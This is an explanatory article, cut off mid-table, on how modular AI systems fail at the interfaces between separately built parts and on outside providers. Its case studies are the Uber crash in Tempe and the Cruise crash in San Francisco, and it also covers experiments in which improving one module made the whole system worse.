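# How modular AI systems fail when their parts are built separately and rely on outside providers

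## Modules, interfaces and providers: the basic ideas

A modular AI system consists of separately built parts that pass work to one another. The parts often come from different teams or companies, and some may run on an outside company's computers. Many AI products are built this way because a language model cannot look up an order or pay out money without other software. Chen, Ye and Wang (2026), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, call these compound AI systems and describe each one by its language models, its other components (search tools, memory, outside programs) and the design that connects them.

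Many failures in modular systems arise in the connections between parts. A system can give a wrong answer or stop working even when every part works as its makers intended. The makers may have made different assumptions, someone may have changed or abandoned a part, or a company may have stopped supplying one.

### A customer-service assistant

An online shop might let customers ask about orders and refunds in a chat window that relies on four pieces of software. A search index holds the shop's policy pages and finds passages relevant to a question. A language model reads the question and the passages and decides what to answer or do. The shop rents this model from an AI company and reaches it over the internet, which makes it a hosted model. The shop's payments team wrote a refund tool, which takes an order number and an amount and sends the money back. An open-source package maintained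 by volunteers connects the other three.

Each of the four is a module, a part with a defined job that someone can build and replace separately from the rest. An interface is the point where one module passes data or requests to another, together with the agreed format. The refund tool's interface has just two fields. Its interface contract also includes everything the module's users may count on in its output and everything its makers assumed about its input, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Suppose the payments team counts money in cents, as payment software often does, but the field is just called "amount". The model enters 20 for a twenty-dollar refund, the customer receives twenty cents, and every format check passes. Engineers call this a silent failure, meaning wrong output that raises no error.

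Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a tool as "a contract between deterministic systems and non-deterministic agents", meaning between software that always answers the same input in the same way and a model that may not. When Anthropic launched web search for its model Claude, its engineers noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. The interface allowed such queries, and the engineers fixed the problem by rewording the tool's description.

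A dependency is outside software, data or a service that a system needs to work. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide to building roughly this kind of assistant, starts with an access key for the company's models and three packages to install. Such packages usually need other packages that the shop didn't choose, which are called indirect dependencies. A provider is an outside organisation that runs or supplies part of the system. The shop has a copy of each package on its own machines but only remote access to the hosted model.

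### Why engineers divide systems

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) is the classic account of how to divide a program. Programmers already expected modules to let separate groups work with little communication, let a group change its module drastically without affecting the others, and let a newcomer study the system one module at a time. Parnas complained that hardly anyone explained where to divide a program.

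Parnas's example is a program that indexes lines of text. It produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then sorts all the rotations alphabetically so that a reader can find a line under any of its words. He divided this program in two ways. In the first, separate modules read, rotate, sort and print the lines, and a small controller runs them. These modules share tables in memory, so each programmer has to know the tables' exact layout, down to the packing of four characters into each machine word. In the second, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get what they need, such as the third character of the second word in line seven. The programmers of those other modules don't know how the lines are stored.

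Both programs work, and they might even be identical once assembled. But changing how the characters are packed means changing every module in the step-by-step division and only one in the other. Parnas therefore proposed a rule he called information hiding, which is to list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change and give each one a module that conceals it from the rest. He noticed that his own better design broke this rule. It fixed the order in which the rotations came out, which no other module needed to know, and this ruled out good ways of building the program later.

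By this standard the shop's assistant is poorly designed. Its modules follow the steps of a flowchart (search, answer, refund), and Parnas thought it "almost always incorrect" to start from one. The decisions most likely to change, such as the length of the passages, the choice of model and the way to write an amount, all affect more than one module. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026), published by Anthropic, warns of one such problem. Developers tune a prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request, to a particular model, and it may work badly with a different model until they tune it again.

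### Modules that nobody can fully specify

Hiding a module's insides is safe only if outsiders have a reliable description of what it does. For a sorting routine, the description is that the output contains exactly the items of the input, and no item comes before a smaller one. A few lines of code can check any result against this description, and a programmer can swap one correct routine for another.

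Nobody can write an equivalent contract for "recognise a pedestrian". It would have to specify whether a person on a scooter or a figure on a billboard counts, and how much of a child must be visible behind a parked van. Developers train a model on labelled examples because they cannot state the rule, so part of the contract is implicit in the choice of examples and the habits of the people who labelled them.

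*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) explains what this does to modular design by comparing a tax program with a system that writes captions for photographs. The tax program has one module for income, one for deductions and one for the text of the return. If a return is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty module by checking each module's output against its input. The captioning system also has three modules: a detector that lists objects with confidence scores, a language model that composes 500 candidate sentences, and a ranker that picks one. For one photograph, the ranker chose "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The photograph contained no blender, but the detector had reported one with low confidence. The language model had put it in an odd sentence, and the ranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. Without a specification, there is no definite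 answer to which module was at fault. An accuracy figure doesn't settle the question either, since "right 95% of the time" leaves open which inputs make up the other 5%.

Kästner and colleagues concede that ordinary software rarely has complete specifications either. Most documentation is informal, and many modules have none. But they argue that engineers can usually write a specification for an ordinary module when a dispute arises, and cannot do so for a learned one. They also show that ordinary modules can interfere with each other. One plugin for the blogging software WordPress replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and the weather plugin no longer recognizes it. Each plugin works when tested alone, so Kästner and colleagues want engineers to test the assembled system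 as well as its parts. They do not conclude that engineers should stop dividing systems into modules, although with machine learning a team can instead train one model to go from input to final action, which is called an end-to-end system.

Six years earlier, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) had described the same weakness as a maintenance problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, summarizing it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model that predicts from *n* input signals learns to weigh each signal in light of the others. If the typical values of one signal shift and the model is retrained on the new data, the weights of the other *n* − 1 may all change. Changes can also affect other teams' models. Suppose one team's model produces scores that are too high, and a second team's model has learned to compensate. When the first team corrects its scores,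 the second team's predictions become less accurate. As a remedy, Sculley and colleagues suggested using a frozen copy of the signal, which programmers call a pinned version, although its data gradually goes out of date. They were also concerned about undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, because the owner cannot warn their users about changes.

Hosted language models have the same weakness. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left half of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement almost perfectly, so a developer may come to rely on behaviour the prompt doesn't specify. When the researchers moved the prompts to other versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20%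 on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because the models followed each instruction less well as the list grew. The tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, which are now old, and newer models probably handle long lists better.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often enforce only part of the contract. The study examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a language model. AI agents that could not see the code derived the conditions the program should impose at each place, other agents extracted the conditions it did impose, and human reviewers checked the work. The programs left 63% of the expected conditions partly or wholly unmet, and only 5.3% of the places met all of theirs. In a research assistant called STORM, for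 example, a model judges whether a user's topic is acceptable and is instructed to reply "Yes." or "No.", but the code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". It therefore accepts the topic if the model replies with a lower-case "no" or refuses to answer.

Weng and colleagues use a strict standard that counts partial enforcement as a gap, and most gaps are not dangerous. They traced 114 of about 1,700 gaps to a possible security harm, such as an unauthorised action. They also usefully distinguish between strengths of enforcement. The shop can ask the model, in the prompt, never to refund more than the customer paid. It can have the refund tool reject larger amounts. Or it can give the model no way to pay out money, so that a person has to issue the refund. A prompt alone fails whenever the model makes a mistake or a customer persuades it to break the rule. In the 40 programs,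 67% of the conditions imposed through the request itself had no stronger enforcement.

Format checks offer limited protection. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Specifications* that model providers' structured output formats mostly constrain the syntax of an answer, not its meaning. To show the harm a wrong meaning can do, they cite an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about a refund. The airline eventually had to honour what the chatbot had written.

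The boundaries between modules nearly disappear inside the model. Shazal and Koen note that several teams in a large shop contribute instructions and tools to one assistant, which has "no strict module boundary", so the pricing team's edit sits in the same text as the checkout team's rules. Testing each capability separately also misses some problems. A merchant who asks whether there is enough stock to cover a 15% markdown needs pricing and inventory together, but the tests for each capability cover only its own half. Shazal and Koen advise against giving every team its own agent, because each hand-off loses information. They cite comparisons at several companies but give no figures.

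### Ten modules in a row

Suppose that a request passes through ten modules in sequence and that each is right 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is the product of the separate chances:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₁₀ = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

So about one request in ten meets an error somewhere in the chain. With twenty such modules, 82% of requests get through without an error, and with fifty, 61% do. For a chain of ten to reach 99%, each module would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. A reliability handbook on the website of NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, traces the rule behind these figures to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War.

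Errors in two modules are independent if an error by one on a given request makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. Errors in the shop's assistant are not independent. The model misstates the refund policy perhaps one time in a hundred when it is given the right passage, but nearly always when it is given last year's policy. An error in one module therefore tends to cause errors in later modules on the same request.

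This clustering need not make the total worse. If each of the ten modules is wrong on 1% of live requests, the share of requests without any error must lie between 90%, when no two errors coincide, and 99%, when they all do. The 90.4% is already close to the bottom of that range. But developers usually measure each module's 99% accuracy on clean test inputs. In service, a module receives whatever the previous one produced, and its error rate may be several times higher. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) reports this pattern in agents built from modules, where one module's wrong prediction spreads to those that depend on it and predictions become less reliable as the chain deepens.

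Shared errors do the most damage where one module backs up another. Two modules that each fail on 1% of requests, independently of each other, both fail on one request in 10,000. If a single event can disable both, they can fail together on as many as one request in 100. Engineers feared such a common-cause failure when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down together on 3 September 2026.

The product also leaves out failures in the connections between modules. For example, all ten modules can pass their own tests while the refund tool pays out cents instead of dollars.

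### Mismatch, decay and reliance on a provider

Modular systems have three broad types of failure, which are easiest to tell apart by what changed and who had the power to change it.

In a mismatch, two modules rest on different assumptions about what passes between them. The fault is there from the first day, though it may take an unusual request to expose it. The cents and dollars are one example. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes another common one, in which a lookup fails and the next module treats the missing answer as a "no". In the shop, the search index times out and returns an empty list, and the model tells the customer that no refund policy exists. Neither team would find this fault by testing its own module. Someone has to test the two together, with the timeout included.

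Decay starts in the dependencies. The shop's own code stays the same, but a new release of the connecting package renames a field, or the volunteers who maintained the package move on and nobody fixes its security holes. Programmers use the term "dependency drift" for breakage caused by changes on an outside schedule. The shop can pin the package to one exact release and upgrade when it is ready, but until then it keeps every flaw in the old release.

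The shop has less control when it relies on a provider, because it has no copy of the model. The AI company can replace the model, suffer an outage or close the shop's account. The shop can pin a model version, but only for as long as the company keeps running it. The shop can also arrange a fallback, a second model that takes over when the first is unavailable, but that model has undocumented behaviors of its own.

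Song argues that most changes in an agent's behaviour begin outside the team that owns it, when someone upstream retires a model, revises a policy or introduces a new data format, and that the team learns of them from defects in live use. The paper gives no figures to support "most". Song's remedy adapts design by contract, an established method in which programmers state what must be true before a piece of code runs, what must be true afterwards and what must never change. The team writes down the behaviour it expects, separately from the prompt and the model, and reruns a fixed set of checks (regression tests) whenever something outside changes.

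One incident can belong to more than one family. Suppose the AI company replaces its model, and the new one writes "20.00" where the old one wrote "2000". The provider's decision triggers the failure, but the underlying cause is that the "amount" field never had a specified unit.

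## Road accidents in Tempe and San Francisco: a wrong label decided the car's response

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. In both accidents, one module mislabeled something the sensors had detected, and the modules after it acted on the label. Investigators found no broken sensor or crashed program in either car.

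Both companies divided their driving software in the usual way. A perception module combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects and labels each one. A prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planning module then chooses the car's path and speed. The perception module passes on far less information than the sensors collect, so someone has to decide what to leave out.

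### How the Uber car lost track of a walking woman

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used data the car had recorded. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB explains that the prediction module relied on an object's goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on the object's label, so an object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane normally got the goal of driving along that lane. The tracking history was the series of locations where the sensors had already detected the object.

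The software labeled unknown objects "other" and assigned them no goal. It treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Whenever perception changed an object's label, prediction stopped using the object's history, as if the object had just appeared. The NTSB gives no reason for this rule. Perhaps Uber's engineers thought that a new label often means a new object.

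The woman was crossing from the median on the car's left, and the car was in the right-hand of two through lanes. The distances below are based on the speeds the car recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Distance (metres) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 102 | other (from lidar) | standing still |
| 4.2 | 82 | vehicle | standing still |
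| 3.9 | 76 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | 50 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 48 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 28 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The radar detected the pedestrian first and estimated her speed. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, but the software treated this as a new object with no history or speed. It labelled the object "other" and, for the next second, predicted that she would stay where she was, because it assigned no goal to objects with that label. Then it changed the label to "vehicle", which cleared the history again. After 0.3 seconds with that label, the software had enough history to predict movement, but it based the direction on the label. It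 predicted that she would continue along the left lane, as a vehicle there would.

After that, the software alternated between two wrong predictions. Just after each change of label, it predicted that she would stay still, and if the label lasted, it predicted that she would travel beside the car. It did not predict that she would be in the car's lane until the last second and a half before the crash.

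The car had plenty of room. At 44 mph it covered 19.8 metres a second, so at first detection it was about 19.8 × 5.6 ≈ 110 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², roughly 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* = 19.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

Uber also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s². The car would travel about 25 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, or 41 metres in all. About 2.2 seconds before impact, it passed the last point where it could have stopped in time within these limits. By then its sensors had been detecting her for more than three seconds.

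The discarded position history was enough for a rough estimate of when the woman would enter the car's lane. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the median. At 3.9 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the median. She had therefore walked 3 metres in 1.7 seconds. The left lane was about 4 metres wide, so at the same pace she would reach the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before impact. The lidar detected her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds before impact. Sensor readings in traffic are noisier than these figures, but a straight line through the two positions would have correctly predicted her path while the car was still about 75 metres away.

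Perception never labelled her a pedestrian, but even with that label, the prediction module might not have predicted that she would cross. It gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was more than 100 metres away. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing path from a pedestrian's measured speed only if perception kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

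People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed in such places, even though the company's prediction software left this out. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between junctions. Uber's training course included motorised dummies to prepare operators for such crossings.

Testing each module alone would probably have missed the problem. In a perception test, the wrong labels for the woman with the bicycle would have been a few errors among many correct results. A prediction module tested on objects with steady labels would have had all the history it needed. The fault appears only when testers feed the perception module's changing labels into the prediction module and check the object's predicted path.

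### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the label changed back to "bicycle", and the object's predicted path was now in the car's lane. Just 0.3 seconds earlier, the planning software had prepared to steer around the object, but there was no longer room. The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency, one that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software was programmed to withhold braking for one second.

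Uber called this action suppression. Its engineers were worried about false alarms, in which the software would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The one-second delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the human operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

When the one-second delay ended, the software could brake up to its limit, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard merely to reduce the speed of impact. Together, the delay and this rule left little chance of hard braking in a real emergency. An emergency was by definition a collision that the permitted braking could not prevent, and after another second at 43 mph the car would be almost 20 metres closer. The permitted braking would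 still not be enough unless the hazard moved out of the way or turned out to be false.

That is what happened in Tempe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The lost second may have mattered less than the limit on how quickly braking could increase. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under Uber's limits would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre can be reasonable in software under development. It objected to combining this with a rule against braking to make a crash less severe, which left the operator as the only protection.

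The operator's phone account records show a television programme streaming throughout the trip, and the camera inside the car shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and start to brake. Uber's design assumed that the operator would watch the road, much as one module makes assumptions about another. Uber could have checked this assumption, since the camera recorded every trip, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

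### Two braking systems in one car

The Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted came with Volvo's emergency braking system, City Safety, which could warn a driver about a pedestrian or cyclist ahead and brake if the driver did nothing. The system worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to make the switch-off automatic.

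The companies had two reasons for not running Volvo's system and Uber's software at the same time. Uber's added radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake module's designers also had not decided which command should take priority if both systems sent one at once. Either system could work in the car alone, but neither company had built its part to share a radio band and a brake module with the other's.

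After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. It ran 20 versions with different walking speeds and angles for the woman, because her exact movements were uncertain. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It did not need to stop completely to miss her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

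Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, while the Uber car was doing almost 44 mph 1.5 seconds before impact. But the NTSB also had results from outside tests. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, restaged the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, had found that another Volvo with the same generation of equipment could avoid an adult crossing its path at up to 37 mph. The factory system would probably have prevented the death or at least made the impact much less severe.

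City Safety was simpler than Uber's system because it only had to recognise an obstacle ahead and brake. Uber's software could also follow a route and change lanes, but in an emergency it braked less readily than the system it had replaced. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing one safeguard without adding another of equal strength. It did not claim that Uber should have left both systems running with their radars interfering.

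### A side impact in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing the road against the signal on the far side of the junction walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the taxi.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and later filed a redacted copy of the analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the analysis is heavily redacted (Stanford CIS, 2024). Exponent also relied on data from Cruise. However, its findings about the dragging count against Cruise, which makes them easier to believe.

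Unlike the Uber car, the taxi had labelled the woman correctly. It had tracked her for 35 seconds by the time the Nissan struck her. Its tracking became intermittent in the second after that collision, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before reaching her. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before impact, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped.

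A module that Cruise called the Collision Detection Subsystem estimated whether the taxi had hit something, on which side and how severely, and chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic. It determined the side from the tracked object's position just before impact. At that moment the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The tracking data did not match her real position, so the module recorded a side impact although she was in front of the car. The programmed response to this side impact was to pull over.

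A collision detector is needed when something is very close to the car, which is also when the lidar's view is most limited. Cruise's detector took the location of the impact from tracking data that the limited view had already made inaccurate. The same poor view therefore caused errors in both the tracker and the detector, a small example of common-cause failure.

At this stage it made no difference whether the software recognised her as a pedestrian, because the collision module treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person. An uncertain label therefore led to the cautious choice, unlike in Uber's prediction module, where the uncertain label "other" had led to a careless one. But Cruise apparently had no equally cautious default for an uncertain location.

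The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end. But Cruise's map had the wrong label on the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the taxi's position as a valid stopping place, and the taxi moved instead of staying still. Exponent named the side-impact label as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor.

The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). A check for mechanical faults ended the pullover. The woman's legs were obstructing one rear wheel, so it was turning out of step with the others, and the taxi's software treated this as a fault and stopped the car. The check had nothing to do with pedestrians, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines the timelines in the published investigation, estimates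 that the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet without it.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the wrong label isn't enough to explain what the taxi did. The taxi's recent data showed a person a few feet away, then a collision, then no person, which he calls a "vanishing pedestrian". A human driver would have assumed that she was still somewhere nearby, but no part of the software treated her disappearance as a reason to stay still and ask for help. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it had already started pulling over. Koopman would have had the car wait for them. He also doubts that the map error is much of an excuse, because maps will always contain errors and a safe design has to tolerate them.

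Koopman and Exponent also disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The conclusion about the taxi is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided her. She landed in the taxi's lane at about that moment, so software that waited for her to land would have needed to react instantly. But the Nissan had struck her 2.1 seconds earlier, in full view of the taxi's cameras. Exponent is probably right about human drivers, who need longer to react, but Koopman's argument about the software is stronger than Exponent's.

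Cruise recalled the software in 950 units in November 2023. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) places the defect in the Collision Detection Subsystem alone. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Most road testing would miss a failure that rare, since by Cruise's count its cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total. Cruise fixed the subsystem with a software update and reported that a taxi with the update would have stayed where it was.

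Updating one subsystem does not address Koopman's other criticisms. Before the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane. Its prediction software had predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and she was. Koopman argues that speeding up towards a person in a crosswalk conflicts with California's traffic law and leaves less time to react to surprises. No module failed at that point, so a search for a faulty module would miss the taxi's acceleration.

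Information also went missing between Cruise's teams. A remote operator had seen the woman on the taxi's bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen the taxi pulling over. But the company's incident team first classed the event as a minor collision, because the remote centre had described it that way. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer went through the remote centre's data, and the wider company learned that the taxi had dragged her. Cruise's managers failed to point out the dragging when they met regulators later that day. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* reports that the chief executive resigned and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

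### How much the modular design explains

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the death in Tempe was the operator's failure to watch the road while her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not blame the system's division into modules.

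That is a fair account of who should have prevented the death, but it gives less attention to how several engineering and staffing decisions came to depend on the operator alone. Uber held back emergency braking, assuming the operator would step in. It also switched off Volvo's system, which left her as the backup for that too. In the autumn of 2017, it removed the second operator from each car because a new tablet had made it easier for one person to record events while driving. Each decision was easier to defend as long as the remaining operator was alert. Uber had reason to doubt that, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months before the crash. The NTSB also cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails.

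Uber's repairs are better evidence about the software. The company kept perception and prediction as separate steps, but an object now kept its earlier positions when its label changed. Uber also allowed for pedestrians who cross between junctions, ended the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018, the software labelled the woman correctly 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also included other improvements, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped, but it does show that a modular system could handle the case. Uber removed the fault without switching to an end-to-end system, which would have had no such label between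 perception and prediction.

The fault was therefore in what information one module passed to the next and what the next one kept. Parnas's rule of information hiding allowed the perception module to hide how it arrived at a label. But the prediction module needed some indication of how reliable the label was, and this label had changed several times in about a second. The captioning system that described a blender on a cake had a similar weakness.

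The modular design also made both crashes easier to explain. Because the perception module recorded a label for each object, the NTSB could match every label to the path predicted from it and find the rule that discarded the object's history. Exponent could separate the error about the side of impact from the error about the lane edge. Cruise could repair its collision module without rebuilding the rest of the car's software, but it may have been tempted to stop there because the repair was easy.

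The conflict over the Volvo's brakes is a stronger case against building parts separately. Uber could change its tracking rule alone, but it needed Volvo's help to decide which braking command should take priority. Both companies knew about the incompatibility before the crash and accepted it. Afterwards, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies agreed on when each system would have priority. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

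## Experiments in which improving one module made the system worse

Uber and Cruise each repaired the software that had failed, and in both companies' tests the repaired version handled the crash better. In several experiments, however, improving one part made the whole system worse, contrary to what engineers normally expect.

The simplest exception is the one Sculley and colleagues described, in which one model keeps compensating for another's error after the error has gone. Suppose a distance module always reads 2 metres too high, and a braking module trained on its readings has learned to subtract 2. With an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the figures are:

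| | Distance module's output | Distance the braking module uses | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 32 | 30 | 0 |
| Bias removed | 30 | 28 | −2 |
| Braking module retrained | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Removing the bias makes the distance module perfectly accurate but leaves the system wrong by 2 metres. Halving the bias would leave the braking module wrong by 1 metre. Testing the distance module alone would show an improvement in both cases.

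### People standing in for repaired modules

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) experimented on the captioning system that described a blender on top of a cake. They wanted to know which of its three modules (the detector, the language model or the ranker) was most worth improving. Building a better version of each would have taken a lot of work, so they paid people online to correct the modules' output.

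The experiment used 1,000 photographs. Workers corrected one module's output, the researchers fed the corrected version to the remaining modules, and workers rated the resulting caption. For the detector, workers looked at the photograph and added or removed objects and activities in the module's output. For the language model, they removed sentences that were clumsy or made no sense. They did not see the photograph, because the language model doesn't receive it either. For the ranker, they picked the best of its top ten captions.

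| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three modules | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the ranker helped more. When people corrected the activities, the share of good captions fell slightly, by seven photographs in 1,000. That drop could be chance, but the lack of any gain is more telling. The detector was already fairly accurate on activities, and the language model often couldn't fit the corrected verbs into a sensible sentence, producing captions such as "A woman holding an office".

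The harm is clearer in single photographs, such as one of a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". After workers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although the picture contained no person. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the correction made this worse by raising the detector's confidence in "glasses" from 0.63 to 1, which favoured sentences that mentioned glasses.

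The experiment also offers a practical way to trace errors like the blender caption to a module, by correcting one module's output and measuring how much the system improves. All the corrections and ratings cost only $1,850. The measured gain is an upper limit, though, because a real repair is rarely as good as a person's correction.

### When retraining does not help

Retraining the braking module solves the problem of the 2-metre bias. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) looked for harm that remains after retraining. They call an improvement self-defeating if the new upstream module scores better on its own test but at least one downstream module scores worse than before, even after the team has retrained all the downstream modules.

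To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream module's avoidable error into three terms. Let *E* be its actual error and *E*₀ the lowest error that any model could achieve from the original data. Let *E*₁ be the lowest error that any downstream model could achieve with this upstream module, and *E*₂ the lowest for the kind of downstream model the team has chosen. Then

*E* − *E*₀ = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) + (*E*₂ − *E*₁) + (*E* − *E*₂)

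The first term, the upstream error, comes from information that the upstream module loses or distorts. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A downstream module would then have little information for identifying breeds.

The second term, the downstream approximation error, arises when the information is available but the team's kind of model can't use it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an upstream module that places points on a plane and a downstream module that separates two classes of points with a straight line. A better upstream module places the points more accurately, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so a straight line separates them less well than before.

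The third term, the downstream estimation error, arises when a good enough model exists but the team has too little training data to find it. An update that cuts the upstream error by 2 percentage points but adds 3 points to the estimation error makes the downstream module 1 point worse.

When two upstream modules feed the same downstream module, part of the upstream error depends on how well the two complement each other. Wu and colleagues call this the upstream compatibility error. If an update makes one module more accurate but also makes it always agree with the other, the downstream module no longer gains any information from having both outputs.

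### Better depth estimates, worse detection

Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a system for detecting cars and pedestrians with two side-by-side cameras. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the size of this shift, called the disparity, gives the distance:

distance = *C* / disparity

where *C* is a constant that depends on the cameras. The upstream module estimated the disparity for every pixel. A fixed formula turned the estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and downstream modules searched the cloud and the images for cars and pedestrians.

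The researchers trained one version of the upstream module to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. They judged both by disparity error, which averaged 1.28 for the first version and 1.21 for the second, so the second counted as the improvement. They trained the detectors from scratch for each version and scored them by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and lower when it raises more false alarms.

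| Detector | Original version | Improved version | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
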